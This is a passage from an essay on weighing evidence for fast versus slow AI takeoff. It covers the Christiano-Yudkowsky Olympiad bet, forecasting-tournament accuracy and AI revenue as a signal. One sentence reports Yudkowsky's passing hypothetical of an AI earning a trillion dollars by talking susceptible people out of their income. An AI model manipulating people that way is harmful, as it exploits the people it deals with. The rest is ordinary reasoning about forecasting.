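Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Duhem argued that scientists can only test hypotheses in groups. One of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, was Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The accepted theory implied that light should travel faster in water than in air if it consists of particles, and faster in air if it consists of waves. Foucault's result favored waves. Duhem pointed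 out that the prediction for particles also relied on assumptions about how water acts on them, so the experiment could not show whether the particle hypothesis or one of those assumptions was wrong.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes correct. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan did not exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit required Einstein's general relativity.

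In both cases the repair led to a new prediction that astronomers could check with a telescope. Anyone who blames Christiano's loss on his assumptions about Olympiad problems rather than his view of takeoff should want a similar check. His forecast for the hardest problem held through the 2025 contest, which is a partial check. He was wrong about how soon an AI would solve enough of the other problems in a single contest. That mistake concerns the contest and the pace of AI mathematics, and it leaves open how abruptly AI will transform the economy.

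On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), a result confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis and some auxiliary assumptions together entail the result, but the assumptions alone do not. This rule is far too permissive, because a suitable assumption always exists. For example, the slow view and the assumption "if takeoff is slow, an AI will win gold by 2025" together entail the medal, so the medal confirms slow takeoff. The same reasoning with "fast" in place of "slow" makes the medal confirm fast takeoff too.

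So the auxiliary assumption needs independent support. Some philosophers also require that nobody used the result in constructing the theory or its auxiliaries, because a theory built to fit a known fact could not have been contradicted by it. Christiano's statement that theorem proving was a neglected field meets this requirement, since he published it in February 2022, before the result was known. Others object that whether people thought of a theory before or after learning the result is a historical accident and should not affect whether the result supports it. The stricter rule seems safer for takeoff views, because they are loose enough to fit almost any single result with a little adjustment.

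A correct forecast can also seem to support unrelated beliefs held alongside it, which philosophers call the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Suppose an observer gives a 30% chance that Olympiad problems are easy for machines and a 40% chance that takeoff will be fast, and sees no link between the two. The chance that both are true is then 12%. If a machine wins a gold medal and the observer raises the first probability to 70%, the chance of both rises to 28%, but the chance of fast takeoff is still 40%.

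### How the evidence divides

Quine held that beliefs can be tested against experience only as a whole. If a result could never bear on one belief more than on another held with it, there would be no way to tell how much the medal bears on takeoff. Elliott Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, answered this with likelihood ratios. His example is a patient who tests positive for tuberculosis on a kit that came from one of two companies. The first company's kit is positive for 997 of every 1,000 people with the disease and 2 of every 1,000 without it. For the other company's kit, the figures are 990 and 5.

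A positive result favors tuberculosis by about 500 to 1 if the first company made the kit and by 198 to 1 if the second did, so it is strong evidence of disease either way. But it is hardly any evidence about who made the kit. It favors the first company by 997 to 990 if the patient has tuberculosis, and the second by 5 to 2 if not. Although the result tests the hypothesis that the patient has tuberculosis together with an auxiliary assumption about who made the kit, nearly all the evidence bears on the hypothesis.

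For the Olympiad bet it may be the other way round. Take as the auxiliary assumption that problems of medium difficulty are within reach of the methods available in 2022, given some effort. The following probabilities of gold are invented:

| | Medium problems within reach | Medium problems out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 24% | 4% |
| Slow takeoff | 20% | 4% |

Gold then favors "within reach" over "out of reach" by a factor of 6 if takeoff will be fast and 5 if it will be slow. It favors fast over slow takeoff by a factor of only 1.2 under "within reach", and not at all under "out of reach".

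These probabilities are compatible with the two men's forecasts. If Yudkowsky gave "within reach" a 60% chance, his probability of gold is 0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 4% = 16%. If Christiano gave it 25%, his is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%. A gold medal would still double the odds favoring Yudkowsky over Christiano, but mainly because Yudkowsky was more optimistic about Olympiad problems. Suppose an observer sees no connection between that optimism and takeoff, and gives "within reach" a 42.5% chance, midway between theirs. That observer would expect gold with probability 12.5% if takeoff will be fast and 10.8% if it will be slow, a ratio of about 1.16.

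The model used earlier to discount a few hours' thought gives a quicker estimate, without naming the other beliefs. This time the fraction $w$ is the part of the gap that came from the takeoff views alone. If it is a quarter, and the rest was noise around a shared 12%, the forecasts become 11% and 13%, and the ratio for gold is

$$\frac{0.13}{0.11} \approx 1.2$$

which is about a quarter of a bit, and moves an observer from 50% to 54%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.89/0.87, or 1.02 in favor of slow takeoff.

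The quarter is also an invented figure, but it is not hard to arrive at. If general views of AI accounted for half the gap, and views on takeoff in particular accounted for half of that, then views on takeoff would account for a quarter of the gap. If they accounted for a tenth, the ratio would fall to 1.07.

This assumes that the noise pushed the two forecasts apart, but it could have pushed them together. Yudkowsky started from the Metaculus figure and said his probability was "at least" the number he gave. If his view of takeoff alone would have implied 20%, and Christiano's alone 6%, the medal should shift the odds toward Yudkowsky's view by more than the factor of two they recorded. Neither man worked out such a forecast, so nobody can rule this out. Still, someone who doesn't know which way the noise pushed should usually assume that it accounts for part of the gap.

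### Skill, timelines and takeoff

The medal may be evidence about how well Yudkowsky forecasts, how soon powerful AI will come, or how abruptly it will come. Christiano listed these separately and announced a different update for each. They became harder to keep apart over time. After the Manifold market resolved, a commenter on the bet post said they had lost track of which models of AI had produced the disagreement. As the commenter remembered it, people had conflated slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

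Someone who has no opinion on takeoff might defer to good forecasters. If this person trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives fast takeoff 90% while the other gives it 30%, the person's own belief is 60%. If a milestone result then doubles the odds in favor of the first forecaster, the weights become two thirds and one third, and the person's belief rises to 70%. This update doesn't require a link between the milestone and takeoff, but it does assume that whoever is better at forecasting contest results is also better at forecasting takeoff, and to the same degree. One question is also a poor basis for judging skill. Christiano remarked that such updates are slow going and that a larger portfolio of bets would have been better.

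The medal is more direct evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about how fast takeoff will be. How much it should shift belief about takeoff depends on how someone thinks the two are linked. Suppose an observer, like Christiano, raises the probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and thinks fast takeoff is 45% likely if it arrives by then and 25% likely if it arrives later. The observer's overall probability of fast takeoff rises from 30% to 33%. A second observer expects an early takeoff to be slower, because unused hardware has had less time to accumulate, and thinks fast takeoff is 15% likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 and 35% likely if it arrives later. With the same change in timelines, this observer's overall probability of fast takeoff falls from 30% to 27%.

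Christiano said that an AI winning IMO gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. That change is much larger than his update on timelines, so most of it must come from something else. He wrote that gold would suggest takeoff is limited "by sociological facts and engineering effort" rather than by the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning. He seems to think that if effort is the limit, a concentrated burst of it can produce a lot of progress quickly.

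This adds an intermediate claim, and the evidence weakens at each step. Suppose hard takeoff is 70% likely if effort is the limit and 10% likely if it is not. Christiano's 30% then implies a one-third chance that effort is the limit, and his 50% implies two-thirds. To move him from 30% to 50%, the medal would have to be 4-to-1 evidence that effort is the limit, even though it would be only 2.3-to-1 evidence for hard takeoff. He would have had to give gold a 16% chance if effort was the limit and 4% if it was not.

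That might have been reasonable if a small team had won the medal in 2023 with a clever theorem prover. It looks too strong for the medal AI actually won, which came after years of scaling up general language models. The method matters a good deal for this argument, even though it made no difference to the bet.

Christiano also said that a gold medal would be some evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general. Yudkowsky holds that the future is hard to predict, while Christiano thought he understood AI well enough to be justified in finding a gold medal surprising. Evidence of overconfidence moves someone who is 70% confident of a slow takeoff closer to even odds, but it should do the same to someone who is 95% confident of a fast one.

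### Whether near-term accuracy carries over

Anyone who defers to good forecasters assumes that accuracy over a few years indicates good judgement about the longer term. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some data on this assumption. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and paid them for accuracy and for persuading others. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts in relevant fields. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

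Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on four AI benchmarks. Three of these are MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio in favor of experts |
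|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Superforecasters averaged 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%. On Olympiad gold alone, the experts' figure is very close to Christiano's 8%, so his forecast was ordinary for an informed person in 2022. He outperformed the superforecasters by a factor of about 3.5, a larger margin than Yudkowsky's over him.

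Over all 38 questions, the most accurate group beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who had seen only the four results above would conclude that the experts were clearly the better forecasters.

The experts' lead over superforecasters on AI questions did not carry over to climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, where the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. Although the experts in the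 two fields were different people, the pattern suggests that part of the AI experts' success came from optimism about their own subject that happened to be right.

Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, also did well. Individual forecasters failed to beat either, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the median beat trend extrapolation. So a good score on questions like these doesn't require any theory of AI. It was still possible to do badly, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

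The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the rest. If people who forecast more accurately over three years also had more accurate views about this century, the most accurate participants should have leaned one way or the other. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence" about whose long-term assessments to believe.

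The correlation is missing partly because people who disagreed about the long run often agreed about the short run. The original tournament report, quoted by a commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), noted "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. When two groups give an event the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever happens, so no number of such questions can favor one group's view over the other's.

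The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* still reports a noticeable spread in forecasts of near-term AI outcomes, with AI experts expecting somewhat earlier dates for some capabilities. But most of the long-run disagreement evidently came from beliefs that the short-run questions did not address. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later project by the institute, supports this, since short-run questions accounted for about 1 percentage point of a roughly 20-point gap in forecasts of catastrophe.

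Karger and colleagues also suggest a less flattering explanation. Participants argued for four months, with money on offer for persuasion, and neither side moved the other much. The researchers would find this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing clues about a distant future, but less so if people look for confirming evidence when they run little risk of being embarrassed by the result. In that case, people answer a 2025 question more carefully because they could soon be proved wrong, and there is little reason to expect their accuracy on it to predict their accuracy on long-range forecasts.

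A correlation near zero is still weaker evidence than it sounds. Most participants were already good forecasters, and the effect of skill is hard to detect among people who differ little in skill. The long-run estimates may also be unstable. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the effect would probably be smaller among tournament participants, but random variation of this kind would hide any real correlation. Another commenter on the 2023 announcement pointed out that some of the strongest records elsewhere, including those of Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, belong to forecasters who put AI risk higher than the average superforecaster does, but admitted that this sample was tiny and far from random.

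The tournament's main limitation for the takeoff dispute is that it measured beliefs about risk. Someone can expect a fast takeoff to go well or a slow one to end in catastrophe. The question closest to takeoff was about very large GDP growth. AI experts gave this a higher probability than other participants did, but no such growth has yet occurred to test their answer. Few of the 38 resolved questions were about AI, so the overall accuracy scores mostly reflect other subjects.

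The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, far more than Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad, but it would be evidence about when AGI arrived rather than how abruptly.

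## Views that never stated a probability

Everyone in the tournament had to give a number for each question. People who argue about takeoff elsewhere seldom do, and a likelihood ratio requires a number from both sides. Suppose people who expect slow takeoff give some milestone a 30% chance, and people who expect fast takeoff give no figure. If the milestone happens, the likelihood ratio in favor of fast takeoff is the missing probability divided by 0.3. The ratio is 3.3 if the fast-takeoff side would have said 100%, 1 if they would have said 30%, and 0.33 if they would have said 10%. The same event can therefore support either view, and by the time it happens, each side has a reason to prefer a missing number that favors its own view.

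Verbal forecasts slightly narrow the range of probabilities a forecaster might have meant. "I would not be surprised" fits 10% about as well as 50%. A bound is more useful. If someone says "at least 45%" and a rival says 30%, the likelihood ratio is at least 1.5 in the first person's favor if the milestone happens, and at least 1.27 against them if it does not.

When a view's holders have not stated a probability, an opponent or observer has to assign one. This imputed prediction may be a fair reading of the view, but nobody can check it against anything the holders committed to.

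### The offer to bet on anything

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of people who found arguments like Christiano's convincing get "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view had been more wrong than right about 2015 to 2020, to the extent that it predicted anything about those years. When the two talked later that day, Christiano's main complaint was that people can't claim events surprised their opponents unless they stated their own expectations beforehand.

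Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet on Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model. Christiano guessed that its revenue would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he'd have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. He might be talked into betting against Christiano's forecast, on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to bet on a single threshold instead, because only big jumps in value would surprise him, not failures. They then considered a bet that Christiano would win if revenue followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it was jumpier, but neither had a way to measure jumpiness. Programmers might also be slow to adopt a much better tool, and competition might keep its revenue well below its value to users.

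Christiano later offered publicly to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky replied that they might not disagree about anything close at hand, since both knew that extending a straight line is usually a good short-term forecast and would extend the same lines until the end was close. Christiano thought they probably did disagree, but said that if they didn't, Yudkowsky should not claim in five years that the world looked as he had described. Christiano was right, because shared forecasts favor neither view.

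Yudkowsky had a demand of his own. Christiano was the one who thought the future fairly predictable, so he should publish what he expected over the next five years. Yudkowsky would object where he disagreed, and Christiano could collect credit for the rest. Christiano did not see what anyone would learn from this. If he listed 20 events he thought unlikely and two of them happened, readers would have nothing to compare the two with. He wanted Yudkowsky to say 20% where he said 5%, on several questions at once. With five such questions, if they are independent and none of the events happens, the ratio is

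$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.80}\right)^5 \approx 2.4$$

in Christiano's favor. If exactly one happens, it is about 2 in Yudkowsky's.

Forecasts published by only one side are still useful, because readers can compare them with a market or a site like Metaculus. In September, Christiano predicted that the chip maker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, because he thought it could not keep charging such a large markup. Yudkowsky offered no competing prediction but said that a wise reader should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. Nvidia later became the world's most valuable company. That looks bad for Christiano's forecast, but Yudkowsky gets no credit because he had not forecast it either.

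In a later conversation that year, Cotra suggested betting on how many of a basket of AI performance measures would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected this to fail too. He thought that both sides believed their own view fitted the present world well, so each would look up the trend, adopt it as their forecast and tell the other that they ought to be predicting something else. Betting would be easier, he thought, if neither side could see the graphs and both knew only the values for, say, 2010 and 2011. This is a good diagnosis, because forecasters who have seen the data mostly repeat it, and their theories change the forecast too little to notice.

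People kept arguing about which of the two had refused to bet. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner complained that Christiano had tried to get Yudkowsky to bet, with almost no success, and gave Christiano a lot of credit for trying. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. People could use physics to predict that a probe would one day reach the Moon long before they could predict what rockets would do in five years. The defender said that Yudkowsky had no special knowledge of the next few years, but had repeatedly offered to bet against a whole list of Christiano's predictions, as someone who expects the future to be choppy should. Turner replied that Christiano would then have taken all the risk while Yudkowsky judged him against a baseline in his own head.

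Turner's argument is stronger. Expecting the future to be unpredictable is itself a forecast, and it can be expressed in probabilities. Suppose Christiano gives 80% to some quantity landing in a narrow range, and Yudkowsky gives 50% because he thinks the range is too narrow, though he doesn't know whether the quantity would land above or below it. A result inside the range then favors Christiano by a factor of 1.6, and a result outside it favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.5.

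### Track records without numbers

In May 2022, the Metaculus forecaster Jotto999 joined the quarrel with *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), which accused Yudkowsky of taking credit for a record he did not have. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who always says that something bad is brewing, never says when, and reminds everyone of it after each fall in the market. Jotto999 argued that people who want a forecaster's prestige have to register their forecasts beforehand, word them so that everyone agrees on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck.

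Yudkowsky mocked Metaculus on Twitter because its forecasts for general AI kept moving earlier, which he thought was the obvious direction. He had no public forecasts on Metaculus himself. He had explained elsewhere that he avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities "for fear that my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". He conceded only that his behavior seemed to imply a median AGI date well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky could not know how good his intuitions were without testing them.

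Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, was the first to object. Although he found the tweets obnoxious, he said Yudkowsky had not claimed a great forecasting record in any of the quoted remarks. Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied".

Yudkowsky then claimed one success. In April 2022, after the Metaculus date had moved about five years closer, he had tweeted a question about what the site would be forecasting in three more years. He counted the question as an implicit prediction of another such move, which came within a month. Eli Tyre replied that nobody could have held him to that prediction. If the date had not moved again, Yudkowsky could have said that he had only asked a question, and most likely everyone would have forgotten the tweet.

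Another commenter, artifex, pointed out that the prediction was easy in any case. The Metaculus date moved so much that artifex would give it an 80% chance of moving five years earlier at some point in any three-year period. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain of such a move, the likelihood ratio in his favor over that forecast would be only 1.25. The site's median later went from June 2036 to July 2043 between July and September 2022, then came back to 2038.

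The shift that Yudkowsky mocked also had an innocent explanation. David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, wrote that he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to build a single system that could both play games and handle language. DeepMind then built one, Gato, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Someone who saw only the change in date could easily have concluded that he had been slow to notice what AI could do.

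Some replies defended not giving numbers. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, shared a list of points from Elizabeth van Nostrand, who thought precise forecasting suits only a small subset of problems, often not the most important ones. Someone can be right that a stock is overpriced without knowing when it will fall. But she also thought precise forecasts are much harder to fake than other kinds, and that people who predict vaguely and take credit for whatever happens haven't earned it.

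A commenter called lc thought that people worried about AI could only lose by publishing dates, since nobody would survive to credit a correct forecast of catastrophe and opponents would use a wrong one against them. Christiano, who had already made his Olympiad bet, said something similar about bets in general. He thought it was easier to taunt someone for losing a bet than to gloat about winning one, and suspected that he and Yudkowsky might both end up worse off.

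These are understandable reasons for not stating a probability, and they are not evidence for or against the view. Where the fast view has no stated probability and there is no reasonable way to estimate one, an observer's odds should stay the same.

### Reading a prediction into AI revenue

Christiano proposed measuring AI's effect before growth turns explosive by the yearly revenue of large, general deep learning systems. On the slow view, this revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars by then. It reaches less on the fast view, but Christiano did not know how much less. He guessed somewhere between $10 million, the scale of a roughly ten-person project, and $10 trillion, just short of the slow view's figure.

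He then spread the fast view's probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale. There are six factors of ten between the two ends, and each gets a sixth of the probability. If *R* is a level of revenue in dollars, the chance on the fast view that revenue gets that far before takeoff is the share of the scale above *R*. On the slow view it is 1 for any level up to $10 trillion. So when revenue reaches *R* and takeoff has not happened, the ratio in favor of slow takeoff is

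$$\frac{1}{(13 - \log_{10} R)/6} = \frac{6}{13 - \log_{10} R}$$

Christiano expected revenue of about $1 billion in 2023. Reaching that level covers two of the six factors of ten, which leaves the fast view with two thirds of its probability and gives a ratio of 1.5 in favor of slow takeoff. At $100 billion, one third is left and the ratio is 3, enough to move an observer from even odds to 75% for slow takeoff. Christiano was annoyed that fast-takeoff proponents, particularly Yudkowsky, did not acknowledge the revenue as evidence. He thought their view was compatible with almost any revenue, while his own practically required what was happening.

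The size of the update depends on where the scale begins and ends. Christiano said that slow takeoff is not strictly refuted until AI revenue approaches $100 trillion a year, and he was willing to move the upper end there. Someone who thinks it was always obvious that ordinary software could bring in $1 billion should start the scale at that amount. Someone who thinks AI might earn a great deal before takeoff, but not more than $10 trillion, could put all the probability in the last factor of ten.

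| Revenue reached without takeoff | $10 million to $10 trillion | $10 million to $100 trillion | $1 billion to $10 trillion | $1 trillion to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| $3 trillion | 11 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 1.9 |

Each column after the first gives the ratio for slow takeoff if the fast view's probability is spread evenly over the range in that column's heading. At $100 billion in revenue, the ratio ranges from 1 to 3 depending on the column, and revenue alone can't show which column is right.

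In September 2021 Yudkowsky said that if there was still no AGI in ten years, he could imagine AI companions being "a hundred-billion-dollar industry" and would be only mildly surprised if AI was a big deal by then. But when Christiano described a scenario with trillions of dollars invested in AI research and revenues probably in the trillions too, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He could think of ways for AI to earn a trillion dollars, such as talking hundreds of millions of susceptible people out of their income, but he did not expect them to happen.

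Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, but these remarks fit the last column much better than the first. They also predate Christiano's argument. The even spread is hard to defend as a reading of Yudkowsky in particular, because it gives revenue only a one in three chance of reaching a level he had described as quite possible.

### Where AI revenue stands

By late 2026 AI companies' combined revenue was about $100 billion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and the other AI companies together very probably add more than the remaining $19 billion. Christiano had thought revenue was on track for $10 billion within two or three years of 2023, if not faster, and Anthropic's run rate alone is now about eight times that.

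A run rate projects recent sales over a whole year, so for a growing company it is higher than what customers have paid. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue equivalent to about $67 billion a year. The difference is small on a logarithmic scale. With Christiano's original range, $67 billion gives a ratio of 2.8, $81 billion gives 2.9, and $200 billion for the whole industry would give 3.5.

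Christiano suspected that cost would be a more reliable measure than revenue, because revenue depends on accounting questions such as whether a transaction happens within one firm or between two. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages a little over $100 billion a year, so using cost gives roughly the same position on the scale.

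The argument uses only the level of revenue, not its growth rate. Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Growth from $65 billion to $81 billion in three months is a rate of about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, an industry at $100 billion would take a little over five years to reach $10 trillion. It may take longer, since Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. If revenue instead grew tenfold a year, it would pass every level in Christiano's range within two years. The ratio for slow takeoff would then climb without limit, even though the takeoff might well count as fast under his own four-year test.

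### Can a theory be silent about revenue?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, objected to the whole procedure. He expects explosive change less than two years after people widely understand how AGI algorithms could work. He regarded language models as some other kind of software, not an early form of AGI, so his belief in fast takeoff did not constrain his forecast of their revenue. Christiano had treated that lack of a prediction as a probability spread evenly from $10 million to $10 trillion.

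Byrnes compared this with the law of conservation of energy, which has no bearing on the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be absurd to treat the law as spreading probability evenly over half-lives from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then to mark it down once the real value is known. Someone who believes in the law and has to forecast the half-life will use their other knowledge of nuclear physics. In the same way, Byrnes would forecast revenue from what AI products can do and how big their markets are.

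Christiano replied that any view of takeoff has some implications for revenue. If systems that are not AGI transform the world before AGI arrives, that is a slow takeoff. Anyone who predicts a fast one is therefore predicting that such systems will not earn tens of trillions of dollars first, and some level of revenue has to count against their view. Christiano allowed that the whole update might come as revenue rose from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, if that was the step Byrnes considered improbable. He also said he wanted to know what was true, not to score Byrnes, and would keep asking which views fitted the evidence whether or not their holders had stated a prediction.

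Byrnes then suggested that language models might level off at about the importance of the internet or the car, which would be enormous by ordinary standards but wouldn't change how people should think about AGI. Christiano asked what probabilities he gave to different plateaus, and what principle made $1 trillion possible but $10 trillion impossible. Byrnes answered that the low end had never been in doubt, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. He argued that Christiano's view combined an obvious prediction, that AI would pass $1 billion, with a controversial one, that it would pass $100 trillion, and that evidence for the first should hardly change anyone's belief in the second.

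Christiano disagreed that it had been obvious. He had not known in advance whether models trained to imitate people could handle customer support or write useful code, and he considered revenue a reasonable summary of how much they could do. He thought the rapid growth in abilities, revenue and investment was almost certain if scaled-up deep learning was going to be transformative and perhaps 25% likely if it was not, a ratio of 4. His own probability had risen from 25% to 50%, which he called a factor of two. In odds it is a factor of three, and a ratio of 4 would have taken him to 57%. But that update concerns whether deep learning leads to transformation soon, so someone could accept all of it and still expect the last stretch to be abrupt.

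Each of them is right about part of the range of revenue. Fast takeoff limits revenue, whereas conservation of energy doesn't limit the half-life of tritium, so the analogy fails near that limit. The analogy holds at lower revenues, where a person who expects fast takeoff can forecast from the same market information as everyone else. Someone who did so would have been no more surprised by $100 billion than Christiano was.

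Christiano identified one version of the fast view that limits how large other AI can grow before AGI without any claim about what today's systems can't do. If AGI is only a few years away, other AI has no time to grow large first. At its recent pace, Anthropic would reach a revenue run rate of about $1.1 trillion in three years, far below the tens of trillions that slow takeoff requires. People who hold this version disagree with Christiano mostly about timelines.

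An observer who can't decide between Christiano's reading and Byrnes's can average them, giving equal weight to the even spread, under which revenue had a one in three chance of reaching $100 billion, and to a version of the fast view that makes $100 billion as certain as the slow view does. The fast view's chance is then two thirds, and the ratio is 1.5 in favor of slow takeoff, which moves an observer from even odds to 60%. A ratio of 1.5 seems fairer than 3 for the revenue so far.

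### Losing slowly and winning late

If the fast view allows anything to happen before the end, ordinary years can only favor slow takeoff or neither view. Byrnes's objection doesn't change this, and Christiano thought it was unavoidable. In his example, Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob thinks it will end at a random time between 0 and 1. Bob's view becomes less likely the longer the world lasts. At time 0.5 the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in Alice's favor, and at time 0.9 it is 10 to 1.

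This is fair to Bob, because the world ending in the first half would refute Alice completely. An observer who starts at even odds gives that a 25% chance, and it would raise belief in Bob's view to 100%. The other 75% of the time, the world survives the first half and belief in Bob's view falls to a third. Weighted by those chances, the average is still 50%. The same goes for revenue on Christiano's original scale. Before AI earned anything, this observer would have given a one in three chance that takeoff would come before revenue reached $100 billion, and a two in three chance that revenue would get there first, lowering belief in fast takeoff to 25%.

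The one result that would vindicate Bob would come too late for anyone to use. In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before the end of the world. Christiano thought this very likely and remarked that Yudkowsky would not "get to win until doom". Yudkowsky said there would be some tiny use in people declaring him right six months beforehand, and Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months.

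The slow view had a similar defense in 2021. Christiano's claim that progress is smooth applies fully only where the economic stakes are high, and he said that no deep learning company was yet close to paying for itself. Yudkowsky thought it a shame that this view could not yet be falsified, since on his own view the world might end before it could be. That defense is now weaker. Dina reported that Anthropic told investors it made a profit on an adjusted basis in the third quarter of 2026, so a sudden large jump by a small team in a commercially important part of AI would now be real evidence against Christiano's view.

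In the later 2021 conversation, the two men looked for results like this that could favor the fast view early on, but neither gave a probability. Christiano said he was surprised whenever a clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing, and he expected such gains to become rarer as fields grew. He would count it as significant evidence against his view if DeepMind beat Google's other AI lab at machine translation the following year with a tenth of the computing. Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size and was encouraged that they had found something Christiano's view ruled out, but he doubted that companies would publish the data needed to check it for expensive models.

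Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof before AI had much effect on world output would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano put the chance of a machine proof before world output grew by a sustained 7% a year at one in three, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%. Yudkowsky would not commit himself. He was confident mainly that such growth would not come before the end of the world, and he put the chance of a proof before the end at perhaps 65% if the end was far off and 40% if it was about five years away. Christiano later added that a proof before 7% growth would not be that surprising, since he also expected such growth to come fairly close to the end.

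On these figures, an automated proof that comes before 7% growth favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.7 if his probability was the 90% that Christiano attributed to him, but only 1.2 if it was the 40% he gave himself. Either ratio would be lower if Christiano, on second thoughts, would have raised his own probability of one in three.

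## Combining several milestones

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, like the Olympiad medal, can move the odds between the two views by a factor of two or three at most. A firmer conclusion requires combining several results, and the right way to combine them depends on how they are connected.

Let $F$ stand for fast takeoff, $S$ for slow takeoff, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ for two results. The likelihood ratio for both results together is

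$$\frac{P(e_1, e_2 \mid F)}{P(e_1, e_2 \mid S)} = \frac{P(e_1 \mid F)}{P(e_1 \mid S)} \times \frac{P(e_2 \mid e_1, F)}{P(e_2 \mid e_1, S)}$$

The last fraction compares the second result's probability under each view, given that the first result has happened. If the first result doesn't change those probabilities, an observer can calculate the two ratios separately and multiply them.

The milestones have to be independent of each other within each view. Suppose someone throws a die that may be loaded towards six. An observer who doesn't know whether it is loaded should expect a second six more strongly after seeing a first. But whether the die is loaded or fair, the first throw has no effect on the second, so each six counts in full as evidence of loading.

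### How many bets would be enough

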